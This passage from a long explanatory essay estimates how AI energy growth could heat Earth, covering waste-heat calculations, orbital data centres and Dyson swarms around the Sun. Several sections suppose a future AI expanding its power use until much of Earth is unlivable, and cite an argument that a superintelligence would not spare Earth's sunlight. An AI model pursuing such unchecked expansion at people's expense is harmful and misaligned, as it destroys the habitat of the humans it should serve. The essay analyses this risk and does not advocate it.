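The figure of 67 years has several problems. The 15 per cent rate comes from data centres over the past five years, and it is realistic for the next few, since the IEA's forecast for 2030 implies growth of about 14 per cent a year. But the calculation applies it to all 633 exajoules of the world's energy use, which grew by only 2.1 per cent a year between 1964 and 2024. Data centres used about 1.5 exajoules of electricity in 2024. At 15 per cent growth, they would need about 40 years just to reach the point where the calculation starts. (That 1.5 exajoules also includes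 data centres doing ordinary work. Each halving of the starting figure adds nearly five years.)

A smaller mistake is in the opposite direction. The result of k = 10 fits a starting temperature of 255 K, which is Earth's radiating temperature as seen from space. But the surface, which is what has to boil, is at 288 K. Starting from 288 K gives k = 9.3 and shortens the time from 67 years to 62.

*The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about the paper, treats 67 years as an upper bound because Earth would become uninhabitable long before it boiled. The post is right about habitability, but it assumes that the starting demand comes only from data centres, and so leaves out the extra 40 years. Balbi and Lingam use two lower thresholds. Modelling of food webs and other links between species suggests that rapid warming of 6 K might cause a global collapse of biodiversity, and at about 12 K heat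 stress could make large regions unlivable for humans and most other mammals. At about 42 K, enough water vapour may reach the upper atmosphere for Earth to start losing its oceans to space.

The table applies the uncorrected energy balance to these thresholds, with 15 per cent growth from 2024.

| Warming | Heat released | Compared with world energy use | Time, starting from all energy use | Time, starting from data centres |
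|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 K | 1,700 TW | 85 times | 30 years | 70 years |
| 6 K | 10,400 TW | 520 times | 42 years | 82 years |
| 42 K | 88,000 TW | 4,400 times | 56 years | 96 years |
| 85 K (boiling) | 220,000 TW | 11,000 times | 62 years | 102 years |

The last two rows overstate how much heat Earth could withstand. In most models, a very moist atmosphere can radiate only about 280 to 300 watts per square metre, however hot the surface becomes, and Earth already radiates 238. An extra 30,000 TW or so might therefore be enough to start warming that stops only after the oceans have boiled.

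With these corrections, data centres would have to grow at 15 per cent a year for about 70 years to warm the planet by 1 K, and for a little over 80 years to warm it by 6 K. The first degree alone would require multiplying their energy use by more than 30,000. Budyko's forecast is a reason for caution about assuming such sustained growth, because growth slowed after he made it. At the average growth rate since 1964, the heat people release would take another four centuries to match the sunlight that Earth absorbs. Nachtrieb and Smith themselves list things that could slow AI down, including expensive electricity, more efficient hardware and a shortage of human-written text to train on.

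Smith works at Blue Origin, which sells rocket launches, and the paper calls collecting solar power in space "the obvious next step". His employer matters little for the algebra, which anyone can check, but it is more of a reason to be wary of the recommendation, since slower growth would also postpone all of the limits.

### A countdown of 6.5 years

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, give a much shorter deadline of 6.5 years, after which they predict an irreversible collapse of the global ecosystem. They assume that global warming is 0.3 degrees short of 1.5 degrees, and estimate that warming the climate by that much takes 1.42 × 10²³ joules. Earth now absorbs about 1.36 watts per square metre more than it radiates, or 2.19 × 10²² joules a year, and at that rate it would take 6.5 years to absorb the estimated amount.

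Waste heat contributes almost nothing to this countdown. The 1.36 watts are mostly sunlight that greenhouse gases keep in. All human energy use releases 0.04 watts per square metre, about 3 per cent as much, and data centres release about a ten-thousandth of a watt. If the greenhouse effect stopped growing and the planet were in balance, today's human heat would warm Earth by only about a hundredth of a degree before Earth radiated it away as fast as it was released, so it would never use up the 0.3 degrees. The paper concedes that carbon emissions are the main cause of the imbalance and that AI's heat is "currently a minor factor". The 1.5-degree limit is a target that governments agreed to in Paris in 2015, not a known point of collapse, and damage increases with warming both below and above it.

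The paper also claims that uncontrolled AI growth could shorten the countdown to four or five years. For waste heat alone to do this, AI would have to release an average of 200 to 430 TW over that period, starting now. That is 10 to 20 times humanity's total energy use. AI machines currently draw 0.055 TW.

### How fast an automated economy could grow

Seventy years of 15 per cent growth is a long extrapolation from today's economy, in which people build the power stations. If robots could build more robots, along with the factories and power stations they need, the economy might grow much faster. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast from US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He assumes that AI can do all the work humans do, including physical work through robots, but that technology otherwise stays the same.

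Today's economy consumes about four fifths of its output and puts most of the rest into replacing worn-out equipment, partly because extra factories would have no workers to run them. An automated economy could make the workers too, so it could reinvest nearly everything. Binder finds that its output could double roughly every year, or closer to every two years without fossil fuels. Growth would be slower at first, with electricity generation taking about four years to double and another two to double again.

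About six and a half doublings of present energy use would warm the planet by 1 K, and nine would warm it by 6 K. If all energy use followed Binder's timetable for electricity and then doubled every two years on fusion power, the planet would warm by 1 K after about 15 years and by 6 K after about 20. *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé, 2026), an economist's paper on how growth might end, similarly places a thermodynamic limit about 26 years after the invention of superintelligence. Both results depend on the boom continuing for decades. Yet copying can be faster than Binder assumes, at least in biology. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks in good conditions, and machines that matched them would double nine times in a year.

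Robot production gives mixed support to these speeds. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, output of humanoid robots has recently doubled every six months, but it reached only about 16,000 in 2025, and most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. Production of robotic arms, which already do useful work in factories, was about 570,000 and takes around eight years to double. Industry is still far from the boom Binder describes, but this doesn't refute his forecast, which begins only when AI can run such machines as well as a person can.

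Growth might also stop before heat becomes a problem. Binder considers a case where machines can do only 19 of every 20 tasks and humans must do the rest. Production could then grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. He considers this a minor obstacle because he expects the remaining tasks to be automated by then. If they were not, energy use would level off at about 400 TW, enough for a quarter of a degree of warming in the simple formula. If humans had to do only one task in 100, the economy could grow 100-fold and cause more than one degree of warming. Governments could also forbid such growth, but Binder doubts that all of them would, since any country that allowed it would soon be far richer and better armed than the rest.

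Waste heat would eventually limit an AI's growth on Earth, but probably not soon enough to protect humans. Some AI servers already run on cooling water at 45 °C, and an AI could design its machines for a hotter planet. In the simple formula, allowing 42 K of warming instead of 6 K would let it use about eight times as much power, or three more doublings. An AI that limited its heat only when its own hardware began to fail would already have made much of Earth unlivable. It could stop earlier for the sake of humans, or it could put its computers in orbit, where their waste heat would go into space without first warming the Earth.

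## Data centres in orbit

An orbital data centre is a satellite, or a group of satellites, carrying computers powered by sunlight. Many proposals use a *dawn-dusk orbit*, which follows the line between day and night on the ground below, so the solar panels are almost never in shadow. A panel there yields three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on Earth, according to *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a cost study by the research organisation Forethought. Most of the light these panels collect would otherwise have missed the Earth, so nobody on the ground loses it. Of the projects companies are now pursuing, orbital data centres come closest to running AI on sunlight that humans do not use.

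### Proposals and test flights

The largest proposal comes from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also owns the AI developer xAI. In January 2026 it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of radio and satellite communications, for permission to launch up to one million satellites. They would orbit at 500 to 2,000 kilometres and exchange data by laser, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The FCC approved the project, now called Starmind, on 25 November 2026, over objections from Amazon, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society, according to the L.A. Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026).

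The approval mainly covers backup radio links, according to TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation*. The FCC has accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for satellites below 600 kilometres, and SpaceX must file a final plan before it goes higher (IBTimes UK, *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan*, 2026). SpaceX had asked for an exemption from deployment deadlines, but the FCC required one working satellite by November 2033, 100,000 by November 2035 and the full million by November 2040. SpaceX told investors that it could start as early as 2028, according to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites*.

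SpaceX has competitors. Marcia Smith's *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) cites a list of nine companies planning data centres in orbit, five of them American. Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin is still waiting for the FCC's decision, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Receives Government Approval to Launch Space Data Centers* (2026). Google's Project Suncatcher, announced in November 2025, would fly clusters of satellites carrying Google's own AI chips. The satellites would be a kilometre or less apart, because laser links carry far more data over short distances. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, and today's links between satellites are much too slow for that. Unless Suncatcher or something like it works, orbital data centres may only be able to run models trained on the ground.

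The hardware in orbit so far is tiny. Starcloud, an American start-up, launched a 60-kilogram satellite with a single Nvidia H100 chip in 2025. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so a one-gigawatt station would need the equivalent of more than a million of them. Starcloud eventually wants to attach computing modules of about 40 megawatts each to a central spine. China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 working satellites and has run one of Alibaba's language models on them. Google has tested its chips in a proton beam on the ground. They survived about 20 times the radiation they would receive behind shielding in five years in orbit, but their memory began to show irregularities at less than three times the five-year dose.

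### Why a vacuum makes cooling harder

Orbital data centres need no cooling water, but cooling them takes a great deal of hardware. People often claim that cooling in space is free. Smith, for example, writes that orbital data centres need no cooling water "since space itself is so cold", but the cold is not the reason.

A computer on Earth loses heat mainly to the air or water flowing past it. Engineers can pack thin metal fins so closely that a cooler the size of a shoebox has several square metres of surface touching the air. In the vacuum of orbit, where heat leaves only as radiation, closely packed fins would mostly radiate at each other, so a radiator has to be spread out flat.

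An object at a given temperature radiates the same amount of heat whatever it faces. Deep space, at about three degrees above absolute zero, helps cool it only because it sends almost no heat back. A satellite has to carry its own radiators, while a data centre on the ground can release heat into its surroundings, and the planet then radiates that heat to space.

### The size of a one-gigawatt station

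A perfect radiator at 300 K emits 460 watts per square metre from each side. A realistic one emits about 90 per cent of that, or 830 watts from both sides together, so a station running one gigawatt of computers needs 1.2 square kilometres of radiator. If the radiator is edge-on to the Sun, it still absorbs roughly 60 watts per square metre of infrared and reflected sunlight from the Earth, which raises the area to 1.3 square kilometres. If it faces the Sun, it absorbs about 120 watts more per square metre even when painted white, and the area rises to about 1.55 square kilometres.

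Forethought's formula gives similar results but wrongly assumes that white paint reflects the Earth's infrared as well as it reflects sunlight. A surface that emits infrared well must also absorb it well. Correcting this small mistake lowers the performance of Forethought's 20 °C radiator by about 8 per cent. Turning the radiator edge-on, which Forethought does not assume, more than offsets the loss.

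Hotter radiators can be much smaller. New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* describes a Starmind satellite with 110 square metres of double-sided radiator and solar panels that generate up to 250 kilowatts. To shed all 250 kilowatts, the radiator would have to be at about 110 °C, but current chips slow down at around 85 °C. At 60 °C, the top of the range that Forethought considers practical for coolant, the radiator would shed at most 140 kilowatts. The computers will probably run well below 250 kilowatts, unless SpaceX develops chips that tolerate more heat or uses heat pumps to make the radiator hotter. A million such satellites would provide 140 to 250 gigawatts, roughly 2.5 to 4.5 times what all the world's data centres use now.

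The solar array is larger than the radiator. Sunlight near Earth delivers 1,361 watts per square metre, so a new array that converted 25 per cent of it, with no gaps or other losses, would need about 3 square kilometres to supply a gigawatt. Forethought estimates about 8 square kilometres, based on the panels of SpaceX's latest Starlink internet satellites. It assumes 20 per cent efficiency, allows for gaps and wiring, and adds spare area because cheap silicon cells lose about 8 per cent of their output each year in orbit.

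### From area to mass and launches

The Starlink-type array weighs 2.2 kilograms per square metre, or about 17,600 tonnes for the one-gigawatt station. Forethought expects a carbon-fibre radiator at 20 °C to shed 175 watts per kilogram, including the mass of its pipes and pumps, which adds another 5,700 tonnes. Forethought also estimates that radiators make up 13 per cent of the whole system's mass, which implies a total of about 44,000 tonnes. Computers and structure account for most of the rest. SpaceX's Starship should carry about 150 tonnes per flight when both of its stages return for reuse, so the station would need around 290 launches.

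The radiator figure is the least certain. The International Space Station's radiators shed 13 watts per kilogram, partly because they run very cold, and at that rate the gigawatt would take 77,000 tonnes of radiator. The same design run at 20 °C would shed about 2.5 times as much heat per kilogram. No radiators as light as the ones Forethought assumes have yet flown at anything like this scale.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

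| Assumption | Mass | Launches | Launch cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case, launch at $250 per kg | 44,000 tonnes | 290 | $11 billion |
| Lighter, warmer radiators (360 W per kg) | 41,000 tonnes | 270 | $10 billion |
| Lightweight solar array | 35,000 tonnes | 230 | $9 billion |
| Space Station radiator design at 20 °C | 69,000 tonnes | 460 | $17 billion |
| Launch at $1,500 per kg | 44,000 tonnes | 290 | $66 billion |
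| Launch at $50 per kg | 44,000 tonnes | 290 | $2 billion |

The price of launch affects cost far more than radiator design does, though radiator design has the largest effect on mass. The current price is roughly $1,500 per kilogram. Forethought estimates that a Starship launch could cost SpaceX about $230 per kilogram if it reused only the lower stage, $93 if each stage flew ten times, and $51 if each flew 25 times. Outside customers might pay much more, since SpaceX would have no low-cost competitor for several years.

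Upper-stage reuse is still at an early point. When Forethought published its study in May 2026, SpaceX had not caught a returning upper stage or flown one twice. The L.A. Times reported that by late November SpaceX had caught one at its Texas launch site, although the booster had exploded the day before.

### Is it cheaper than staying on Earth?

Forethought estimates that AI computing could cost less in orbit than on the ground if launch becomes cheap. On the ground, it estimates that a gigawatt of AI computing costs $37 billion to $43 billion over five years, depending on how the site gets its power. In orbit, it would cost $48 billion with launch at $250 per kilogram, $35 billion at $100 and $30 billion at $50. The two cheaper cases also assume servers 17 and 54 per cent lighter than on Earth, so part of the saving comes from the lighter servers. Forethought doubts that orbital data centres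 will matter much before 2030, but thinks they could provide much of the new computing capacity in the 2030s. Musk has predicted that space will be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years.

Cooling makes up only 2 to 4.5 per cent of the total cost in the two more expensive orbital cases. Chip failures are a harder problem because nobody can replace a broken chip in orbit. Forethought assumes that 9 per cent of the chips fail each year, as in one of Meta's clusters on the ground. At that rate, a satellite loses 38 per cent of its computing power in five years, leaving some of the capacity of its panels and radiators unused. Forethought therefore adds 38 per cent to the cost of everything except the chips. Nobody knows how often chips will fail in orbit over five years.

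The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, is more sceptical. Its report *Data Centers in Space* (2026) warns that large stations would need solar arrays bigger than any yet launched and assembled in space, and that cooling on this scale is also unproven. It adds that radiation could degrade the hardware and that operators might have to retire these satellites sooner than others. In a Brookings Institution commentary, *Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk*, Tokos (2026) objects that SpaceX relied on the idea of orbital data centres when it sold shares to the public, despite open questions about cooling.

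GAO does not estimate how these doubts would affect the cost, but Forethought's figures make an estimate possible. If launch costs $250 per kilogram and radiators are no better than the 1990s design, a gigawatt in orbit costs more than $56 billion, about 50% more than the cheapest option on the ground. At today's launch price, it costs over $100 billion. The sceptics are therefore right about the present, and the favourable case depends on a rocket that has yet to fly cheaply and often.

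Even in Forethought's best case, moving to orbit saves less than a fifth of the total cost, because the computing hardware costs $25.6 billion wherever it runs. This fixed cost also makes any extra expense of orbit smaller in proportion to the total. If Starship comes close to its targets, moving to orbit would add little to an AI's costs and might reduce them, so a developer would have a commercial reason to leave the power grid to households. But it would have no reason to close its existing data centres on the ground, and could add cheap orbital computing to them.

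### What moving to orbit relieves

A data centre in orbit needs no grid connection, evaporates no water and uses no land for power. Forethought estimates that solar power on the ground would take 50 to 100 square kilometres per gigawatt.

Running the computers in orbit also saves most of the fuel that an on-site gas plant would burn. Each Starship burns about 4,500 tonnes of propellant, a little over a fifth of it methane and the rest liquid oxygen. The methane for 290 launches contains about as much energy as the station generates in five and a half months. That is less than 5 per cent of the gas the plant would burn to run the same computers for five years. This comparison excludes the energy used to build the satellites and liquefy the oxygen.

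Low orbit helps much less with heat. An 8-square-kilometre array absorbs about 10 gigawatts of sunlight and emits it all as infrared, some of it after powering the computers. At this altitude the Earth fills about a quarter of a panel's view, so roughly 2.5 gigawatts reach the Earth. In a dawn-dusk orbit nearly all of that is extra heat, as much as a fusion plant on the ground would release to run the same computers. The upper air would absorb part of this heat, and that part would warm the ground less. A perfect 3-square-kilometre array would send about 1 gigawatt to the Earth.

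This hardly matters for now. Even at 250 gigawatts, Starmind would add only about 0.6 TW, and warming the planet by one degree takes 1,700 TW in the simple formula. But an AI that used hundreds of terawatts could not avoid the Earth's heat limit by moving a few hundred kilometres up. It would have to be much further away, where the Earth fills only a tiny part of the view.

### What humans and AI would still share

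Satellites need the same scarce chips and memory as data centres on the ground. They may also use up more solar panels. A gigawatt of steady power takes about 4 gigawatts of panels in a desert and 1.6 in orbit. But the desert panels last 25 years or more, and Forethought expects the satellites to last five. Supplying that gigawatt in orbit for 25 years would therefore take about 8 gigawatts of panels, twice as many as in the desert. Recyclers can recover silver and copper from old panels on the ground, whereas SpaceX plans for its satellites to burn up as they fall back to Earth.

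Launch capacity is another resource that data centres in orbit would share with weather satellites, telescopes and crews. Current US approvals allow Starship 145 launches a year, enough for about half a gigawatt of data centres. If Starmind's satellites weigh as much per kilowatt as Forethought's and last five years, keeping a million of them in orbit would take 20 to 40 Starship launches a day.

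They would also need room in orbit. About 17,000 satellites operate today, so Starmind would multiply that number by about 60. In the worst case, fragments from one collision would destroy other satellites, whose fragments would destroy more, until some altitudes became unusable for everyone. Forethought thinks the risk is manageable with better traffic control. It notes that debris has caused no confirmed failure in about 27,000 satellite-years of Starlink operation.

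That record is less comforting for a fleet of a million satellites. Even with no failures in 27,000 satellite-years, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 9,000 a year, or about 110 such failures annually across the fleet. Breakdowns would add many more. Head Topics' *SpaceX Starmind Approved* reported a warning from Hugh Lewis, a professor at the University of Birmingham, that a failure rate of just 1 per cent could leave thousands of dead satellites in orbit each year. With 200,000 satellites replaced annually, 1 per cent is 2,000. Below about 600 kilometres, air drag brings dead satellites down within years, but at 1,000 kilometres they can stay up for centuries. SpaceX says it will test each satellite at a low altitude before raising it, which should catch early faults but not later ones.

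The satellites would make astronomy harder. The American Astronomical Society expects them to look brighter than Starlink's and to stay visible longer at night, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Plan for 1 Million Satellites Could Waste Taxpayer Dollars* (2026). Their waste heat would also add to the background in infrared observations. SpaceX has promised to coordinate with the National Science Foundation, but the licence does not formally require it to.

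Launches put soort into the upper atmosphere, and satellites that burn up on re-entry leave aluminium oxide there, which may damage the ozone layer. Researchers at University College London estimated that launching a million satellites could raise emissions from launches and re-entries to between 70 and 150 times their current level, according to Head Topics. There is still little evidence on how much harm this would do. SpaceX (2026) argued that the FCC did not need to conduct an environmental review, partly because other agencies already examine SpaceX's launches. The FCC agreed that atmospheric effects were outside its remit and called the concerns about re-entry speculative.

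In its application to launch a million satellites, SpaceX called the project a "first step" towards a civilisation that can use the Sun's full power. *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (NSDPI, University of Virginia, 2026) projects that the AI race will require terawatts of power. Keeping one terawatt of computing in low orbit, with satellites that last five years, would take about 160 Starship launches a day. An AI that wanted much more than that would have a strong reason to make its machines from material already in space instead of launching them from Earth.

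## Collectors around the Sun that leave Earth its light

A *Dyson swarm* is a very large number of separate collectors that orbit the Sun and capture much or all of its light. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in a 1960 paper that astronomers could find other civilisations by the infrared radiation from such structures (discussed in Scientific American's *Revisiting the Dyson Sphere*). Astronomers call any structure that surrounds a star a "Dyson sphere", though popular accounts often describe a single solid shell. *Dyson spheres*, a review by the astronomer Jason Wright, explains that such a shell would buckle and that gravity and light pressure would make it unstable.

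A complete swarm of collectors around the Sun would capture its entire output. Powering AI with the sunlight that misses Earth would require at least part of such a swarm.

### Earth's share of the sunlight

By the time sunlight reaches Earth's distance from the Sun, d, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth, with radius R, intercepts a disc of it with an area of πR². Its share is therefore:

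πR²/(4πd²) = (R/2d)²

With R = 6,371 kilometres and d = 149.6 million kilometres, this comes to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, the same one part in 2.2 billion as before. An AI that collected all the rest of the Sun's light would give up only that fraction by leaving Earth's share alone. It might not accept even that loss. MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* compares asking it to do so with asking a billionaire for 77 dollars.

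The figure also understates the size of the gap, because the Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth. If the swarm is at Mercury's distance from the Sun, the gap must be about 860,000 kilometres across for people on Earth to see the whole Sun. That is 0.0014 per cent of the swarm's area, or 30,000 times Earth's share of the light. Most of the light that passes through the gap misses Earth, and the AI loses it unless other collectors catch it further out.

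To keep the opening in line with Earth, each collector could turn edge-on as it passed between Earth and the Sun. A fixed opening among the collectors would not stay in line, because collectors at Mercury's distance orbit the Sun in 88 days and Earth takes a year. A collector that passed through the middle of the opening would have to stay edge-on for about six and a half hours every 116 days.

### Taking Mercury apart

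A complete swarm needs far more material than people have ever mined. The best-known plan is to take Mercury apart, which Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) propose in *Eternity in six hours*, a paper about using a swarm to power the launch of probes to other galaxies. Mercury is close to the Sun and about 70 per cent metal. Half its mass would provide 3.9 kilograms of reflector for each square metre of a complete swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. The reflectors would focus sunlight on heat engines or solar cells.

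Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity would take 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. Humanity would take nearly three billion years to use that much energy at its present rate, but the Sun emits it in 79 minutes. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore propose using the first collectors to power the mining for the next ones.

The calculation starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. It assumes that a third of the sunlight the collectors catch reaches the mines as useful power. A tenth of this power runs electromagnetic launchers that throw material into space, and the rest goes into processing the rock or is lost. Half of the material is usable, and turning it into collectors in their final orbits takes five years.

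On these assumptions, the first square kilometre of collectors supplies three gigawatts, 300 megawatts of which go to the launchers. Escaping Mercury takes about nine million joules per kilogram, so the launchers lift 34 kilograms a second, or 5.3 million tonnes in five years. Half of that mass is enough for nearly 700 square kilometres of new collectors. If each five-year cycle multiplies the area by that much, six cycles complete the swarm. In Armstrong and Sandberg's own simulation, the swarm takes 31 years, and most of Mercury is dismantled in the last four.

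A collector in this plan takes under three days to produce as much energy as was used to make it. The slow part is processing, which takes five years, but the collecting area still doubles every six to eight months on average. *Terraforming the dwarf planet* (2020), a study of settling the dwarf planet Ceres, treats energy as the bottleneck instead. It assumes that a power system takes four months to produce the energy used to make it, and calculates that growth to full size takes ten years. Both plans rely on a few dozen doublings.

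The blog post *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* (thequantummilkman) describes a serious flaw in the 31-year figure. Towards the end, the swarm would send much of the Sun's output to Mercury. If all of it arrived and became heat, the surface would have to reach 97,000 K to radiate it away, and no launcher would survive. If the builders instead kept the surface at 2,000 K, around the melting point of its minerals, and lost only as much energy to heat as they used for lifting, they would need about 850 years, or nearly 14,000 at 1,000 K.

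But a swarm doesn't have to use the whole planet. In *dyson spheres*, canmom calculates that the pressure of sunlight can hold up a perfect mirror against the Sun's gravity, at any distance from the Sun, if the mirror weighs 1.53 grams per square metre. A sheet that absorbs the light must weigh half that. A complete swarm of absorbing sheets at Mercury's distance would weigh about a ten-thousandth as much as Mercury, or 1.4 per cent as much as the asteroid belt. Builders could lift that much from Mercury in about four years with its surface at 1,000 K, even if half of what they lifted was waste. They could also mine asteroids, which are scattered and so lose heat more easily.

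The panels on SpaceX's Starlink satellites weigh nearly 3,000 times as much per square metre as these sheets. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) points out that hardly anyone has worked out how hard a Dyson sphere would be to build, even with advanced AI. It classes Armstrong and Sandberg's plan as exploratory engineering, which means looking for a plausible route to a technology without predicting when anyone will build it. The plan does reasonably well at finding a route to a swarm, but it doesn't support the 31-year date.

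### What has to come from Earth

People or AIs have to make the swarm's first machines on Earth. A square kilometre of Starlink-type panels weighs 2,200 tonnes. Armstrong and Sandberg take 500 tonnes as an upper limit for the factory, based on a 1980 design for a self-copying probe, though they think 30 grams is achievable, by analogy with seeds and bacteria. Landing on Mercury takes a lot of fuel. If each tonne landed there required 20 tonnes in low Earth orbit, the panels and a 500-tonne factory would need about 360 Starship launches, only a quarter more than a one-gigawatt orbital data centre would need.

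This small start is enough only if the factory can make everything it needs, including computer chips. The reflectors in the full plan weigh 1.65 × 10²³ kilograms. If even a billionth of that had to come from Earth, it would be 165 billion tonnes, almost 90 times the steel the world makes in a year. The 1980 design, whose parts are all fairly conventional, takes 500 years to copy itself. The plan needs far faster machines, and the AI that designs them has to run on Earth's chips and electricity in the meantime.

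### Why a gap is not enough

MIRI's essay describes a hole in the swarm that lets through light "not transformed to infrared", but it leaves out the infrared that Earth would also receive. Like the solar arrays of an orbital data centre, the swarm would give off as heat all the energy it absorbed, unless the AI sent some of that energy out of the solar system. *Dyson spheres on H-R diagram* (2026) explains that a complete sphere gives off exactly as much power as the star inside it.

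If an AI built a complete swarm at Mercury's distance with a perfect gap for Earth, Earth would still receive its usual 1,361 watts of sunlight per square metre. But the swarm would also radiate the Sun's whole output in all directions as infrared, adding about another 1,361 watts per square metre at Earth. Earth reflects 30 per cent of sunlight but absorbs nearly all infrared, so the heat it absorbs would rise from a global average of 238 watts per square metre to about 580.

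The energy balance for fusion heat gives 70 K of warming in this case. That is probably too high, since the upper air would stop much of the infrared before it reached the ground. Adding the extra 340 watts per square meter to the 390 that the surface already radiates gives about 50 K, still far more than humans could survive. The extra heat totals 174,000 TW, nearly six times the amount that might start the oceans boiling away.

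If the collectors left no gap for sunlight, their infrared alone would keep Earth at an average of around 5 °C, but the planet would be dark. *Welfare biology and AI* describes a frozen planet, which would require a swarm that sent its heat somewhere else.

### The solar-cell swarm

In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, Peters (2025) finds that only a swarm of solar cells beyond Earth's orbit could both stay cool enough to work well and let life on Earth continue. At Earth's distance from the Sun, one *astronomical unit* (AU), a complete sphere reaches about 400 K, and solar cells that hot can convert at most 25 per cent of the light into electricity, pv magazine reports. Earth is much cooler at the same distance because it radiates heat from its whole surface, which has four times the area of the disc that catches sunlight. A sphere around the Sun lacks this advantage, as *Dyson Spheres around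 White Dwarfs* (2015) explains.

A swarm beyond Earth's orbit needs no gap, because Earth is between it and the Sun. But its collectors would surround Earth and warm it from every side. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* reports that a complete swarm of this kind would warm the planet by 140 K in Peters's model. This is plausible, since the two simple estimates above give 130 and 175 K for a sphere just beyond the orbit.

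Peters's compromise is a partial swarm at 2.13 AU, near the inner edge of the asteroid belt. It would cover 22 per cent of the sphere at that distance and turn 4 per cent of the Sun's power into electricity, 780 billion times humanity's present energy use. It would warm Earth by less than 3 K, but Peters still thinks Earth would need a system to control its temperature. Peters told pv magazine that a project on this scale was "absurd and comical" today.

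The low warming probably depends on which way the collectors radiate their heat. If they radiated equally from both faces and used all their electricity on site, they would warm Earth by 6 to 9 K. Peters gives them a black outer surface for cooling, which would send more of the heat away from Earth.

Matter is a bigger problem for this design, which needs 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon in a layer about a fifth of a millimetre thick. That is more than 50 times the mass of the asteroid belt and nearly twice the mass of the Moon. Earth and Venus hold far more silicon than any other rocky bodies in the solar system, so an AI that left Earth its sunlight could still have a reason to mine the planet. Thinner cells, or mirrors that concentrated light on fewer cells, would reduce this conflict.

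### Layouts that would keep Earth habitable

An AI that wanted to keep Earth habitable would have several options. All the layouts at Mercury's distance include a gap that lets sunlight reach Earth. The warming figures in the table are rough.

| Layout | Warming of Earth | Cost to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Complete swarm at Mercury's distance | 50 to 70 K | 0.0014% of the light |
| Partial swarm there, taking 1% of the light | 0.6 to 1 K | 99% of the light |
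| Complete swarm there, with an infrared filter near Earth | 0.6 to 1 K | 0.0014% of the light, and a filter with 0.003% of the swarm's area |
| Peters's partial swarm at 2.13 AU | under 3 K | 96% of the Sun's power |
| Complete swarm at 20 AU | 0.6 to 1 K | 400 times the area of a swarm at 1 AU |

The simplest solution is to keep the swarm of collectors small. An AI that took 1 per cent of the Sun's light would have about 190 billion times humanity's present energy use and would warm Earth by a degree at most. This strongly supports the claim that an AI could have vast amounts of energy without harming anyone. But a swarm that doubled every eight months would go from taking 1 per cent of the Sun's light to taking all of it in less than five years, so the AI would have to stop expanding the swarm while it was growing very fast.

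The filter would let an AI use nearly all the light. Like the coating on energy-saving windows, it would let daylight through and reflect heat, and it would have to stop 99 per cent of the infrared. From Earth, a swarm at Mercury's distance would stretch across 45 degrees of sky, so a filter 1.5 million kilometres away would have to be about 1.3 million kilometres wide. At a kilogram per square metre, it would weigh as much as an asteroid 100 kilometres across. It would also have to hold its position against the pressure of sunlight. With the gap, the AI would give up roughly 100,000 times Earth's share of the sunlight, which is still only a few thousandths of one per cent of the light reaching the swarm.

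Moving the swarm outwards also works, because each square metre of a more distant collector catches less light and radiates less heat. At 20 AU, just beyond the orbit of Uranus, a complete swarm would send Earth only about 3.4 watts per square metre. Built from Peters's cells, it would require almost nine Earth masses of silicon, over four times the combined mass of the four rocky planets. A swarm of sheets light enough for sunlight to hold up would have slightly more mass than the Moon.

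An AI that wanted cold computers would have its own reason to build that far out. According to *In Search of Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence Through Dyson Sphere-like structures* (2024), a complete sphere around a Sun-like star has a temperature of 300 K at 1.7 AU and 30 K at 170 AU. An AI might therefore spare Earth most of the heat without intending to. But this would not happen while it was still building close to the Sun, where a given area of collector catches the most power.

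### Searches around other stars

If other civilisations or their AIs have built Dyson swarms, astronomers may be able to detect the waste heat. The largest recent search is Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University in Sweden. In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) examined about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light years, combining data from the Gaia satellite, which measures stars' distances and brightness, with two infrared surveys, 2MASS and WISE. They looked for stars that were unusually bright at infrared wavelengths of 12 and 22 micrometres but showed no sign of being young, since young stars often have warm dust around them.

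Seven candidates remained, all *M dwarfs*, which are small, cool stars. The best-fitting models had collectors at 100 to 275 K that intercepted 7 to 17 per cent of the star's light. Peters's partial swarm would intercept 22 per cent, so it is roughly the kind of structure this method can find.

In *Project Hephaistos*, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) studied the seven stars and three similar ones in more detail. The stars themselves looked ordinary, and those with spectra showed no convincing signs of youth. Dust from colliding planets could produce this much infrared, but astronomers have not seen discs that bright around M dwarfs of this age. Korn and colleagues found no clear explanation for the excess infrared in most cases.

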